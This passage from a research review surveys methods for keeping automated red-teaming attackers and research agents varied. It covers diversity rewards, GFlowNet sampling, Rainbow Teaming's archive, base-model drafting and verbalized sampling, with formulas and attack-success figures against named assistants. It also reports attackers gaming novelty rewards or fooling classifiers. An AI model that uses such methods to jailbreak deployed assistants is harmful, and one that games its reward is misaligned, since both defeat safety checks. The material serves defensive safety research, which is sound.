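He and colleagues then tried a remedy called diversity-aware proposal sampling (DAPS). For each attempt, the model writes several proposals, and the system gives more weight to mechanisms that have been rare among recent accepted edits. By default, the weight is one divided by the mechanism's share of those edits, so a share of 50% gives a weight of 2 and a share of 5% gives 20. The system also rejects proposals too similar to the last 200 accepted edits. Every ten attempts, it measures performance on separate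 data and restores an earlier program if the score inside the loop has risen too far above the score on that data.

The ordinary loop lost 68% of its clusters between attempt 60 and the end of a 300-attempt run, compared with 21% under DAPS. The gain inside the loop under DAPS stayed within 2% of the ordinary loop's. DAPS had a larger effect on separate tests of the intended ability. The table's figures for those tests are estimates, calculated by multiplying each method's gain inside the loop by the share that transferred. The random method drew from a fixed pool of edits that the same model had written at the start.

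| Task | Ordinary loop | Random edits | DAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (reduction in loss) | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Prompt optimization (points) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The ordinary loop gained about twice as much as the random method on the score it was optimizing, but only slightly more on separate tests. Much of its apparent progress therefore came from fitting that score.

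DAPS used these separate tests to decide when to restore an earlier program, which could give it an unfair advantage in the table. He et al. also ran a final test that no part of the system had seen. On this test, 41% of the gain transferred for the ordinary loop and 74% for DAPS. With only the two rules that increase variety, and no access to outside tests during the run, 67% still transferred.

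This is the strongest evidence in these studies that narrowing harmed the research itself. But the two rules also interrupt long series of small adjustments, so some of the benefit may come from less tuning to the score rather than more variety. Most configurations had only three runs, and the models being trained were small.

### Good convergence and premature convergence

Agents should converge when they have good evidence that one approach works best. Chen and colleagues saw this when agents worked on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty. The agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization once it performed better.

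Settling on the wrong family of methods can limit how much agents improve a model. In one test on sycophancy, the researchers restricted agents to supervised fine-tuning but let them construct training data freely. The agents' best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. Allowing one additional kind of training objective raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The team limited to supervised fine-tuning proposed the most methods and still finished last, so the extra attempts did not make up for the missing options. The researchers ran each condition only once.

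In the Athanor experiment, it is harder to tell whether the agents converged too soon, because they never compared their chosen dataset with another under otherwise identical conditions. At hour 36, one agent noticed that the whole team depended on that dataset and trained a new model on other data. The new model scored about 55 when the team's best scored about 62, and the agent dropped it. The comparison was uneven because the team had already spent a day and a half improving models trained on the original dataset. The team's final model scored 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own assistant, so the early choice was at least workable.

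If variety drops while the score plateaus, that may be a warning sign. *Long-MDR* (2026) uses this combination to detect premature collapse while training research agents with reinforcement learning, then returns to an earlier checkpoint. The rule would miss the problem in He and colleagues' loops, where the score kept rising as edits became more repetitive, so detecting that kind of collapse requires a separate test.

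Chen and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar methods do better, by rejecting proposals that a judge model found unsurprising. On the benchmarks, the resulting methods beat the ordinary run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents could therefore produce less familiar methods when required, but those methods were not consistently better.

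### The agents' own post-training

None of these experiments compared agents built from a base model and its post-trained version. He et al. tested three models from different developers and found narrowing in all of them, most severely in Llama-3.3-70B. Those models differ in pretraining, size and post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. He et al. suggest that both pretraining and instruction data favor common kinds of edits, but did not test either separately.

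Further training can also widen the range of ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to propose research and raised its normalized coverage of research approaches from 0.738 to 0.943. The starting model had already been post-trained, and the new training was specifically for generating ideas, so the result does not show how ordinary post-training had affected the model's range.

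A code-editing loop would suit the missing comparison because a base model would not have to run the whole experiment. It could propose the next edit by continuing a log of earlier ones, and a fixed coding agent could implement it. Repeating this with each released checkpoint of a model such as Olmo 3 would show at which stage of training, if any, the proposals become less varied. Comparing the first proposals, written before any feedback, with later ones would help separate the model's initial tendencies from the effect of the loop.

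## Trials of diversity rewards and quality-diversity search

DAPS kept a research agent's edits varied by favoring kinds of edit that had recently been rare. Developers of automated attackers have been trying similar remedies since at least 2023. Some add a diversity reward, a term in the training objective that rewards an attacker for producing outputs that differ from its other or earlier ones. Others use quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack found for each of many predefined types instead of one overall best. Both mainly address the narrowing caused by rewarding success alone. To be useful, the extra variety should expose failures that a narrower attacker misses, or make a target safer after developers retrain it on the attacks, and a higher diversity score alone does not prove that it does either.

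### Paying for novelty

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, tested a diversity reward by training a version of GPT-2 to write prompts that would make a larger version produce toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the text was toxic with a bonus for embedding distance between the prompts in each batch. With this reward, 31% of the larger model's completions were toxic, averaged over two runs, compared with less than 1% when it wrote without a prompt. Without the bonus, the prompts contained little besides the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic.

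The repeated prompts did not work, unlike in the usual collapse, where the attacker repeats a successful attack. The attacker may have found text that fooled the classifier supplying its reward, or it may have settled on those words before finding anything useful. Either way, the bonus kept the attacker searching but did not make its attacks very varied. The paper prints five random successful prompts from each run. All five from one run start with the same word, and those from the other repeatedly use one phrase.

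Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each new attack with the attacker's whole history instead of the current batch. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, set out its objective, which is a weighted sum:

reward = success + new meaning + new wording + entropy bonus − gibberish penalty − KL penalty

An attack scores higher for new wording if it shares fewer n-grams with earlier attacks, and higher for new meaning if its embedding is less similar on average to those of all earlier attacks.

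Zhao and colleagues point out that each new attack changes that average less as the history grows, so an attacker can repeat an unusual attack and keep collecting the novelty reward. Suppose the history holds 10,000 attacks, and the average similarity to them is 0.3 for an ordinary new attack and 0.1 for an outlier. If the outlier's similarity to ordinary new attacks also averages 0.1, the attacker could repeat it about 2,200 times before an ordinary attack scored as more novel. DiveR-CT, their alternative, compares each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbors in the history, so the outlier would get the lowest possible novelty score after 16 copies.

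DiveR-CT also changes the reward for success by requiring only that the average toxicity score reach a threshold. The weight on success rises while the average is below the threshold and falls once it is above, so that novelty then counts for more. An ordinary attacker gets a higher reward for a score of 0.96 than for one of 0.83, although a red team would want to know about both failures.

The table compares the methods on a small target model based on GPT-2. In all three diversity columns, higher values mean more variety. The Vendi score is on a reduced scale.

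| Attacker | Success | Wording | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, lower threshold | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

On this easy target, curiosity greatly increased variety while barely lowering the success rate, and DiveR-CT increased variety further. Accepting a much lower success rate then made the curiosity attacker's wording more varied but added little variety in meaning for either method.

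DiveR-CT also found a new kind of failure. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a safety classifier that recognized more kinds of harm, the attacker began to produce cybersecurity attacks. It had not produced them with the old classifier, and the other methods did not produce them with the new one. Finding these attacks therefore required both a varied search and a classifier that could recognize them.

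### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker that maximizes reward has no reason to keep its second-best attack. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward instead. They used a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a method for learning to sample sequences and other structured objects in this way. Their reward for an attack x is

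R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · p₀(x)^(1/γ)

where s(x) is the toxicity score, averaged geometrically over several of the target's replies, and p₀(x) is the probability of the attack under the original attacker model, which favors natural text. The constants β and γ set how strongly each factor counts. Training minimizes

loss = (ln Z + ln p(x) − ln R(x))²

where p(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing x, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all possible attacks. If the loss is zero for every attack, then p(x) = R(x)/Z, as intended.

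When γ is 1, this target distribution is exactly the optimum of ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning with ln s(x) as the reward. Sampling in proportion to reward does not guarantee variety, because the distribution can be very narrow. At β = 0.1, an attack that always scores 0.9 is about 58 times as likely as an equally natural one that always scores 0.6.

The training procedure may matter as much as the target. About half of the GFlowNet's training examples come from a stored pool of earlier attacks. The attacker can therefore keep learning from a rare success after it stops appearing in new samples, whereas an attacker trained only on its latest batch might lose it.

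Lee and colleagues found that the GFlowNet was sensitive to β. Some settings gave successful but similar attacks, and others gave varied attacks that mostly failed. They therefore added a second stage, in which they collected every attack from training that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness and fine-tuned the original attacker model on this collection, giving each attack equal weight. In one experiment, GFlowNet training took almost 42 hours and the second stage took about two. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google assistant, the attacker's success rate was 12% after the first stage and 85% after the second.

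They then tried attacks developed against that assistant on ten other models. The two-stage attacker succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, had a 98% success rate on the original target but wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on one of the ten other models and failed completely on the rest. The two-stage attacker's added variety exposed failures that the REINFORCE attacker missed, although on models other than the original target.

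Like Gopher, the REINFORCE attacker started as a base model and had a KL penalty, so its collapse cannot be blamed on assistant training.

Stable-GFlowNet, from Kwon and colleagues, addresses a weakness in the training. Nobody can compute the total reward over all possible attacks, and a poor estimate of Z can make training unstable. Their method compares attacks in pairs:

loss = (ln(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − ln(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))²

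Z is the same for both attacks, so it cancels. If two attacks have equal rewards but the attacker writes the first twice as often, training lowers the first one's probability relative to the second's. The method ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards because the difference may be noise in the target's replies or the judge's scores.

Kwon and colleagues sampled 1,024 attacks on a small Qwen assistant from each attacker and clustered the successful ones by embedding similarity.

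| Attacker | Success | Clusters of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 91.7% | 3 |
| Curiosity | 36.8% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Much of the improvement came from a change to the reward. With the earlier loss, a reward that included the reference model's probability led to 14 clusters. Replacing that factor with a rule that rejects only text containing very improbable words raised the number to 67. The pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. Keeping an attacker close to a reference model can prevent collapse into gibberish, but it also limits the attacker to text that is already likely under the reference model.

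The advantage was smaller when Kwon and colleagues tried the attacks on other models. Against gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, Stable-GFlowNet's attacks formed 90 successful clusters, compared with 78 for a model given a few example attacks in its prompt. Results for Stable-GFlowNet varied by about 24 clusters between runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Varied goals, then varied attempts

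In the methods so far, the attacker decides what harm to look for. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the OpenAI method that separates this choice from the attack. A language model first writes a long list of goals or extracts them from existing human attacks. Each goal comes with a yes/no question for a judge model. For example, if the goal is to make the target urge daily exercise, the question is whether the reply does so. The success reward is the judge's probability of "yes".

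The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal, five during training and ten during testing. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. The reward for each attempt is a product:

reward = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × length factor

The similarity factor applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to a simple example of an attack on that goal. For later attempts, the difference factor equals 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Because the factors multiply, an attacker cannot make up for a failed attack by making it more novel. The length factor penalizes long attacks, because Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could look more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

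Ten attempts at one goal will have similar embeddings because they share a topic, even if their strategies differ. Beutel and colleagues therefore find the directions in embedding space that represent the goals and remove them before measuring similarity. They call what remains the style of the attack. Suppose two attacks have embeddings (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44), where the first number represents the shared goal. Their similarity is 0.81, but it falls to zero when the first number is removed.

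The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers had no safety training, so learned refusals should not have limited the results. The table gives averages over ten attempts and three training runs. Higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
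| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific rewards, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Repeated attempts, overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated attempts, style difference | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method recovered much of the style diversity that a success-only reward removes, but it lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points. The success column also counts any harmful reply, whether or not it matches the assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on repeated attempts. The attackers had largely learned to provoke some kind of harmful reply and ignore their instructions, so the replies covered a narrower range of harms than the goals did.

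The split worked better for prompt injection, where meeting the assigned goal was the only way to succeed. The attackers trained on repeated attempts succeeded 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 32% for the one trained on single attempts and 2% without training. All of them had an overall diversity of about 0.2. Among the attackers trained on repeated attempts, rewarding style differences instead of overall differences raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62, but the gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. For this task, most of the variety seems to have come from the varied goals.

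The April 2026 paper *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* also relies heavily on varied instructions. For each goal, a large model writes specific examples, possible disguises for the request and a scoring rubric. The NVIDIA researchers combined these into 36,220 training prompts for Qwen3-8B, an assistant with safety training. Reinforcement learning raised its attack success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training. On unfamiliar goals, such as some coding vulnerabilities, the same attacker's rate rose from 21% to 29%, and an attacker trained against a different target reached 38%.

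Training did not make the attacks more diverse. Successful attacks from the original assistant were slightly more diverse, on average, than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks. Adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both success and diversity on unfamiliar goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed. The researchers leave to future work whether training a target on these attacks would make it safer.

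### Rainbow Teaming's archive

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues use an existing assistant, Llama 2 70B, instead of training an attacker. They use it to fill a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for one combination. The method adapts MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity search that stores the best solution of each type.

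The system starts each pass by picking a stored attack at random and choosing a different cell for the new attack, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. For example, it might pick an attack that uses role play to ask about planning a crime, and choose the cell for fraud and misspelled text.

The assistant then mutates the attack in two steps, changing the risk to fraud and then the style to misspelling. The system discards the result if it is too similar to its parent and otherwise sends it to the target.

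A judge model compares the target's reply to the new attack with its reply to the attack already in the destination cell. It votes several times with the order of the replies swapped, because a judge may favor whichever comes first. If the new reply is more harmful, the new attack replaces the old one. Attacks compete only within their cell, so a strong role-play attack cannot replace a weaker one that uses misspellings.

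After 2,000 passes, about 92% of the stored attacks worked on Llama 2 and Llama 3 assistants, and 98% worked on two less protected models. The success rate rose more slowly when the system wrote each attack from scratch or changed attacks only within their own cells, so attacks that work for one combination help the search find attacks for other combinations. In a version that searched for trivia questions a model would answer wrongly, the search filled 97% of the grid when it reused earlier questions and 90% when it did not.

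A full grid can still contain near-copies. Removing the similarity filter raised the attack success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, as the system reused effective attacks across cells with minor changes.

The number of failures found also depends on the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to generate 1,000 attacks on the 100 harmful behaviors in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. One safety classifier counted 66 successes covering 41 behaviors, while the benchmark's own classifier counted eight covering seven. PAIR, which refines attacks on one behavior at a time, did worse when it used the same assistant to write attacks. It succeeded on 11 behaviors by the first classifier's count and one by the second's. Rainbow Teaming's advantage therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

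Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine the grid with attacker training. They train several attackers at once and periodically give each one the attack styles it already produces most often. Each attacker receives a risk category and a style, and its reward is

reward = P(requested risk) × P(requested style) × toxicity

averaged over the target's replies. An attack that is harmful but belongs in another cell earns little. The attackers share a pool of earlier attacks that reserves space for every cell, so common types cannot crowd out rare ones.

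Their method placed attacks in 97% to 99% of cells against three open assistants, while a GFlowNet attacker reached 75% to 81%. It also raised the QD-score, the sum of the toxicity scores of the best attacks across the grid, from 89 to 101 for Llama 3.1, from 73 to 95 for Gemma 2 and from 97 to 130 for Qwen2.5. When each score is divided by the share of cells filled, the two methods are almost equal on the first two models, and the new method is about 8% higher on Qwen2.5. Most of the gain therefore came from filling more cells, not from stronger attacks within cells.

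The test favors the new method because it measures the same categories that the method's reward uses. Coverage also counts every cell containing an attack, whether or not the attack works. Supervised fine-tuning with the category names in the prompt reached 75% to 83% coverage before any reinforcement learning, about as much as the GFlowNet, so naming the desired cell accounts for much of the result.

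### Surface changes and new strategies

An attacker can earn a diversity reward by making changes that don't matter, such as adding the padding that Beutel and colleagues had to penalize. Beutel and colleagues also report that the curiosity attacker's outputs looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite reasonably high diversity scores. Zhao and colleagues cite phrases asking for satire, jokes, sarcasm and humor as signs of DiveR-CT's persuasive tactics, but a red team might count these as a single strategy of presenting harmful content as comedy.

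Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoFiBreak* that ordinary embedding distance captures strategy poorly. They generated attacks for 50 harmful goals and compared the embeddings of pairs of attacks. In one of their four tests, attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.35. Across all four tests, changing the goal had two to six times the effect of changing the strategy. An attacker rewarded for embedding distance can therefore gain more by changing the goal than by finding a new strategy. Stable-GFlowNet's 134 clusters may similarly differ more in topic than in strategy.

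CoFiBreak rewards strategies directly. For each harmful goal, the attacker writes a group of multi-turn attacks. A judge model labels the strategies in every turn, and an attack earns more for using strategies that are rare in its group. For an attack that uses a single strategy, this part of the reward is

−ln(share of that strategy in the group)

If 80% of the group's strategy labels are role play and 20% are requests for a different format, an attack that uses only role play scores 0.22 and one that only requests a different format scores 1.61. Another term slightly penalizes attacks that mix many strategies.

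This reward alone would let the attacker use one template per strategy. Song and colleagues therefore also remove information about the goal from each attack's embedding, then reward distance from other attacks in the group and from similar ones earlier in training. Only attacks that pass an effectiveness threshold can earn any of these rewards.

CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies against three commercial models as the strongest earlier attackers did. The strategies were counted using a different list from the one in training, so the attacker had not simply learned to satisfy the test's labels. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional framing, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to requests for instructions one step at a time, so an attacker with only one of these strategies would have missed the main weakness of one of the two models.

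Part of this gain may come from a higher success rate. On one benchmark, CoFiBreak's first attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about four times as often as those of the next-best method. Comparing equal numbers of successful attacks, as Damianakis and Psounis did with AutoPI, would separate the effect of success rate from that of diversity.

### The cost in success

Diversity rewards often lower the success rate, as the entropy bonus did for AdvGRPO, and can reduce it to zero. Lee and colleagues got no successful attacks from a curiosity attacker against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat. Zhao and colleagues also saw its success rate drop sharply when they moved from their GPT-2 target to Llama assistants. Both groups were comparing curiosity with their own methods, and more tuning might have helped it, but the results fit the design of its reward. The reward adds its terms together,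 so the attacker can still be rewarded for novelty when almost every attack fails.

Multiplying the terms or setting a minimum level of success prevents this. DiveR-CT's adjustable weight has a similar effect, because it rises when too many attacks fail. Against the Llama assistants, DiveR-CT's attacks succeeded more often than the curiosity method's and were more varied. But if no attack succeeds early in training, these rules give little or no reward for novelty, and the attacker gets no guidance on where to search. Casper and colleagues' bonus was most useful in that situation. Song and colleagues partly avoid the problem by first fine-tuning their attacker not to refuse the task.

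An attacker that succeeds less often can still find more kinds of successful attack. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, an attacker called Jailbreak-R1 succeeded only 7% of the time, but its roughly 75 successes fell into 75 clusters. The attacker trained only for success had about 940 successes in three clusters. The two models differ in size and training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a diversity reward.

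How much diversity lowers attack success also depends on how many attempts a red team can make. When the best of ten attempts was counted, Beutel and colleagues' success-only attacker and those trained on repeated attempts all broke every task, so the extra style diversity did not reduce the share of tasks broken.

### Are retrained targets safer?

To test whether varied attacks are useful for defense, researchers fine-tune a target model to refuse them and then attack it again. Lee and colleagues retrained six copies of Gemma-2b-it, each on 1,024 attacks from a different method. The copy trained on attacks from their own method was the most resistant to the other reinforcement learning attackers, while the other five copies remained vulnerable to Lee and colleagues' method. But two of the rival training sets were poor, because REINFORCE's prompts were almost identical and none of the curiosity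 attacker's prompts worked.

Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their curiosity and DiveR-CT attackers had nearly the same success rate, about 69%. The researchers trained copies of a target model on successful attacks from each attacker, then tested the copies on three collections of attacks from other sources. Copies trained on DiveR-CT's more varied attacks resisted best, followed by those trained on the curiosity attacker's, then those trained on attacks from an attacker rewarded only for success. This is good evidence that variety itself helped, although only for a small GPT-2 model.

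Kwon and colleagues tested more combinations. Each column after the first shows how often attacks succeeded against a target retrained on the named method's attacks.

| Attacks from | Original target | Rainbow Teaming | Earlier GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 64.1% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 83.2% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
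| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

Training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks gave the best protection in every row. The last row is the most informative because Jailbreak-R1 is an independent attacker. The two GFlowNets started from similar models and probably generate similar text.

The number of clusters does not fully explain how much protection each training set gave. Rainbow Teaming's successful attacks formed 33 clusters, nearly twice as many as the earlier GFlowNet's, but training on them gave less protection, even against Rainbow Teaming's own attacks. The number of successful attacks in each training set and their similarity to the test attacks may also matter.

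Kwon and colleagues attribute Rainbow Teaming's weak performance as an attacker to its grid, since its attacks cannot leave the predefined topics and styles. This is a fair objection to any archive, because a failure that fits none of the categories may never appear, however long the search runs. But we cannot tell from the table whether the 83% of Stable-GFlowNet attacks that still worked were outside the grid, because the researchers did not sort them into its cells. Developers can also add an axis after learning about a new kind of failure, and empty or weak cells show them where to look. Methods without a grid have a less visible limit, since they can only learn from failures that the judge detects. DiveR-CT, for example, produced cybersecurity attacks only after a change of judge.

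In Samvelyan and colleagues' own retraining test, the measured benefit of retraining depended heavily on which attacks were used afterward. They built 15 archives of attacks against Llama 2, trained the model to refuse the 1,200 attacks in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The success rate of those held-out attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%, and PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed little. However, the held-out attacks all came from searches against the original model. When the researchers ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model, it reached a 39% success rate, which means the model still failed in about 39 of the 100 combinations of risk and style despite having trained on 12 attacks for each.

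## Trials of base-model sampling and prompting for variety

Diversity rewards and attack archives require a training run or a long search. It is easier to have an existing base model write the first drafts, or to keep the assistant model and change the prompt. Both remedies mainly address the general narrowing of outputs from post-training, although a base model may also refuse less often.

### A base model drafts and an assistant edits

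*BARE* (short for Base-Refine; Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two models. A base model continues a list of three example items with a new one. It starts from the same prompt each time, so earlier drafts do not influence later ones. An assistant model then edits each draft separately, fixing errors and unclear wording but keeping the theme.

Suppose a team needs test requests for a calendar app. Given three examples, the base model might write, "My sister lands at 11:40 pm on Saturday. Block two hours for the pickup and remind me the day before, on Sunday." The day before Saturday is Friday, so the request contradicts itself. The editor keeps the airport pickup and changes Sunday to Friday. The request now has a checkable answer, an event from 11:40 pm on Saturday to 1:40 am on Sunday with a reminder on Friday, and it tests whether the app can handle an event that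 runs past midnight. The original is also useful because it tests whether the app detects a contradiction, so the team could keep both versions.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. In one experiment, they had each setup write 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions, trained a small Llama model on each set, and tested each trained model on 500 GSM8K problems. To measure quality, they showed GPT-4o one generated problem mixed with three real ones and asked it to find the low-quality one. The "passed as real" column shows how often GPT-4o chose wrongly, which would be 75% if it guessed at random.

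| Draft and editor | Mean similarity | Passed as real | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no editor | 0.421 | 51% | 17.8% |
| Base model, no editor | 0.313 | 44% | 22.4% |
| Assistant, edited by itself | 0.422 | 63% | 25.4% |
| Base model, edited by assistant | 0.305 | 54% | 29.8% |
| Assistant, edited by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 70% | 30.8% |
| Base model, edited by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 64% | 35.8% |

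The small model scored 21.8% before this training. The base model's problems were more varied than the assistant's, even though the base model ran at a lower temperature (0.7 against 1.0), and editing preserved the difference. Tan and colleagues did not include a base model in their study of mathematics problems, so this result adds some evidence that post-training reduces the variety of such problems.

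The paper reports a 101% improvement, from 17.8% to 35.8%. Much of that gain comes from the editing, since having GPT-4o edit the assistant's drafts also raised the score, to 30.8%. Using base-model drafts instead added another five points, or 25 test questions. Another table in the paper gives the unedited assistant's score as 22.4%, which would reduce the reported improvement to 60%. The comparison between the two kinds of draft is still informative, because the edited assistant drafts passed as real more often but were less useful for training, plausibly because they were less varied.

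Results on other tasks were less consistent. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the method gave 28.1% accuracy at predicting the output of code tests, compared with 20.6% from training on the assistant's data. With the larger models, it gave 25.6%, slightly below the 26.0% from the assistant's data. The base models' drafts for this task were less varied than the assistants', because the base models copied phrases from the three examples.

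Editing can also reduce variety. The larger base model's emails had a mean similarity of 0.350, compared with 0.450 for the Llama assistant's. After the assistant edited the base model's emails, their similarity rose to 0.406, which removed more than half of the base model's advantage. For newsgroup-style messages, GPT-4o's editing raised similarity from 0.162 to 0.285, above the assistant's own level. A team using this method should therefore measure diversity again after editing.

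### From mathematics problems to attacks and hypotheses

Zhu and colleagues suggest using their method to write evaluation sets, but they didn't test it on red teaming or hypothesis generation. To generate few-shot attacks, Perez and colleagues had Gopher, a base model, continue a list of examples. This is essentially the first half of Zhu and colleagues' method, without the editor. Some of the attacks worked, but the target had no safety training.

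A base model has no assistant habits to limit its range and has not been trained to decline harmful requests. But an assistant that declines to write attacks may also decline to edit the base model's drafts, or may make them harmless. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which supplied no usable prompts in the AutoRed experiment, might discard most of the drafts if used as the editor.

For simple text attacks, a team could skip the editor and run every draft against the target, since an attack that works is useful even if it is badly written. Attacks on agents often must be valid emails, web pages or files, so they need more editing. A base model is also less suited to feedback loops, because it does not reliably follow instructions such as "try again without mentioning the password".

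To generate research ideas, a base model could continue a list of abstracts. Its drafts would probably include invented results, so an editor would have to rewrite them as testable proposals. The editor could also bring back the assistant's preferences, for example by turning an unusual proposal into another combination of existing methods. Asking the editor to match a few examples, as Zhu and colleagues did, would increase that risk.

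Another limitation is that developers of the leading commercial assistants generally do not release the base models. Outside teams have to use open ones, and recent open base models may already have been trained on assistant-style text. But the drafting model may not need to be large. With GPT-4o as editor, drafts from an 8-billion-parameter base model led to 32.8% accuracy on GSM8K, only three percentage points lower than drafts from the 70-billion-parameter one.

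### Several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, from Zhang and colleagues, needs only an assistant and a different prompt:

1. Ask for several answers, usually five, each with an estimated probability.
2. Keep all of them, or draw one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
3. Repeat until there are enough answers. Thirty answers take six calls.

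The user can get less typical answers by asking only for those with a probability below some limit, such as 10%. In the researchers' tests, lower limits gave more varied sets of answers.

Zhang and colleagues reason that an assistant asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while an assistant asked for a distribution of jokes gives a typical distribution, which should be closer to what the model learned in pretraining. To check this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas.

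A model may describe a distribution well but sample from it badly, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states. One prompt in that paper tells a model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Such poor sampling is a reason to have an ordinary program make the random draw in step 2.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of direct requests. Some of the gain comes from asking for a list, because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid them. Human raters scored how different pairs of outputs were on a scale of 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with a list that included probabilities, so the list accounted for nearly all of the gain. For stories, the averages were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so nearly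 all of the gain came from adding probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for probabilities with its answers had little or no advantage over asking for a plain list on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possible ones with a plain list and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A team should therefore try the plain list first.

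The extra variety can lower quality somewhat. GPT-4.1's story score fell from 59.7 to 54.5 under the standard method. The score was 58.9, with slightly more variety, when the researchers asked for five stories at a time over several turns of one conversation.

Zhang and colleagues also used verbalized sampling to generate training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions per prompting method, another model supplied the solutions, and the researchers trained three small models on the questions and solutions. Without this training, the small models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8%. With it, accuracy was 30.6% for questions from direct requests, 34.3% for plain lists, 36.1% for verbalized sampling and 37.5% for its multi-turn version.

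Some of the questions were faulty. One of the nine that the paper prints describes an angle bisector that cannot exist. Another asks for the probability that a point in a triangle lies within a certain distance of a side, although every point does. Such errors may do little harm in training data, but in a test they can make a correct model look wrong.

The researchers report that verbalized sampling does not make assistants less safe. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but it also suggests that the prompt would not get an assistant to write attacks if it would otherwise refuse. The method could still help an attacker model that accepts the task, for example by having it list strategies with probabilities and then write an attack for each. Some of the added variety may be superficial, since part of the gain from such prompts on the mathematics problems studied by Tan and colleagues came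 from changes to names and numbers.

### Personas for attackers

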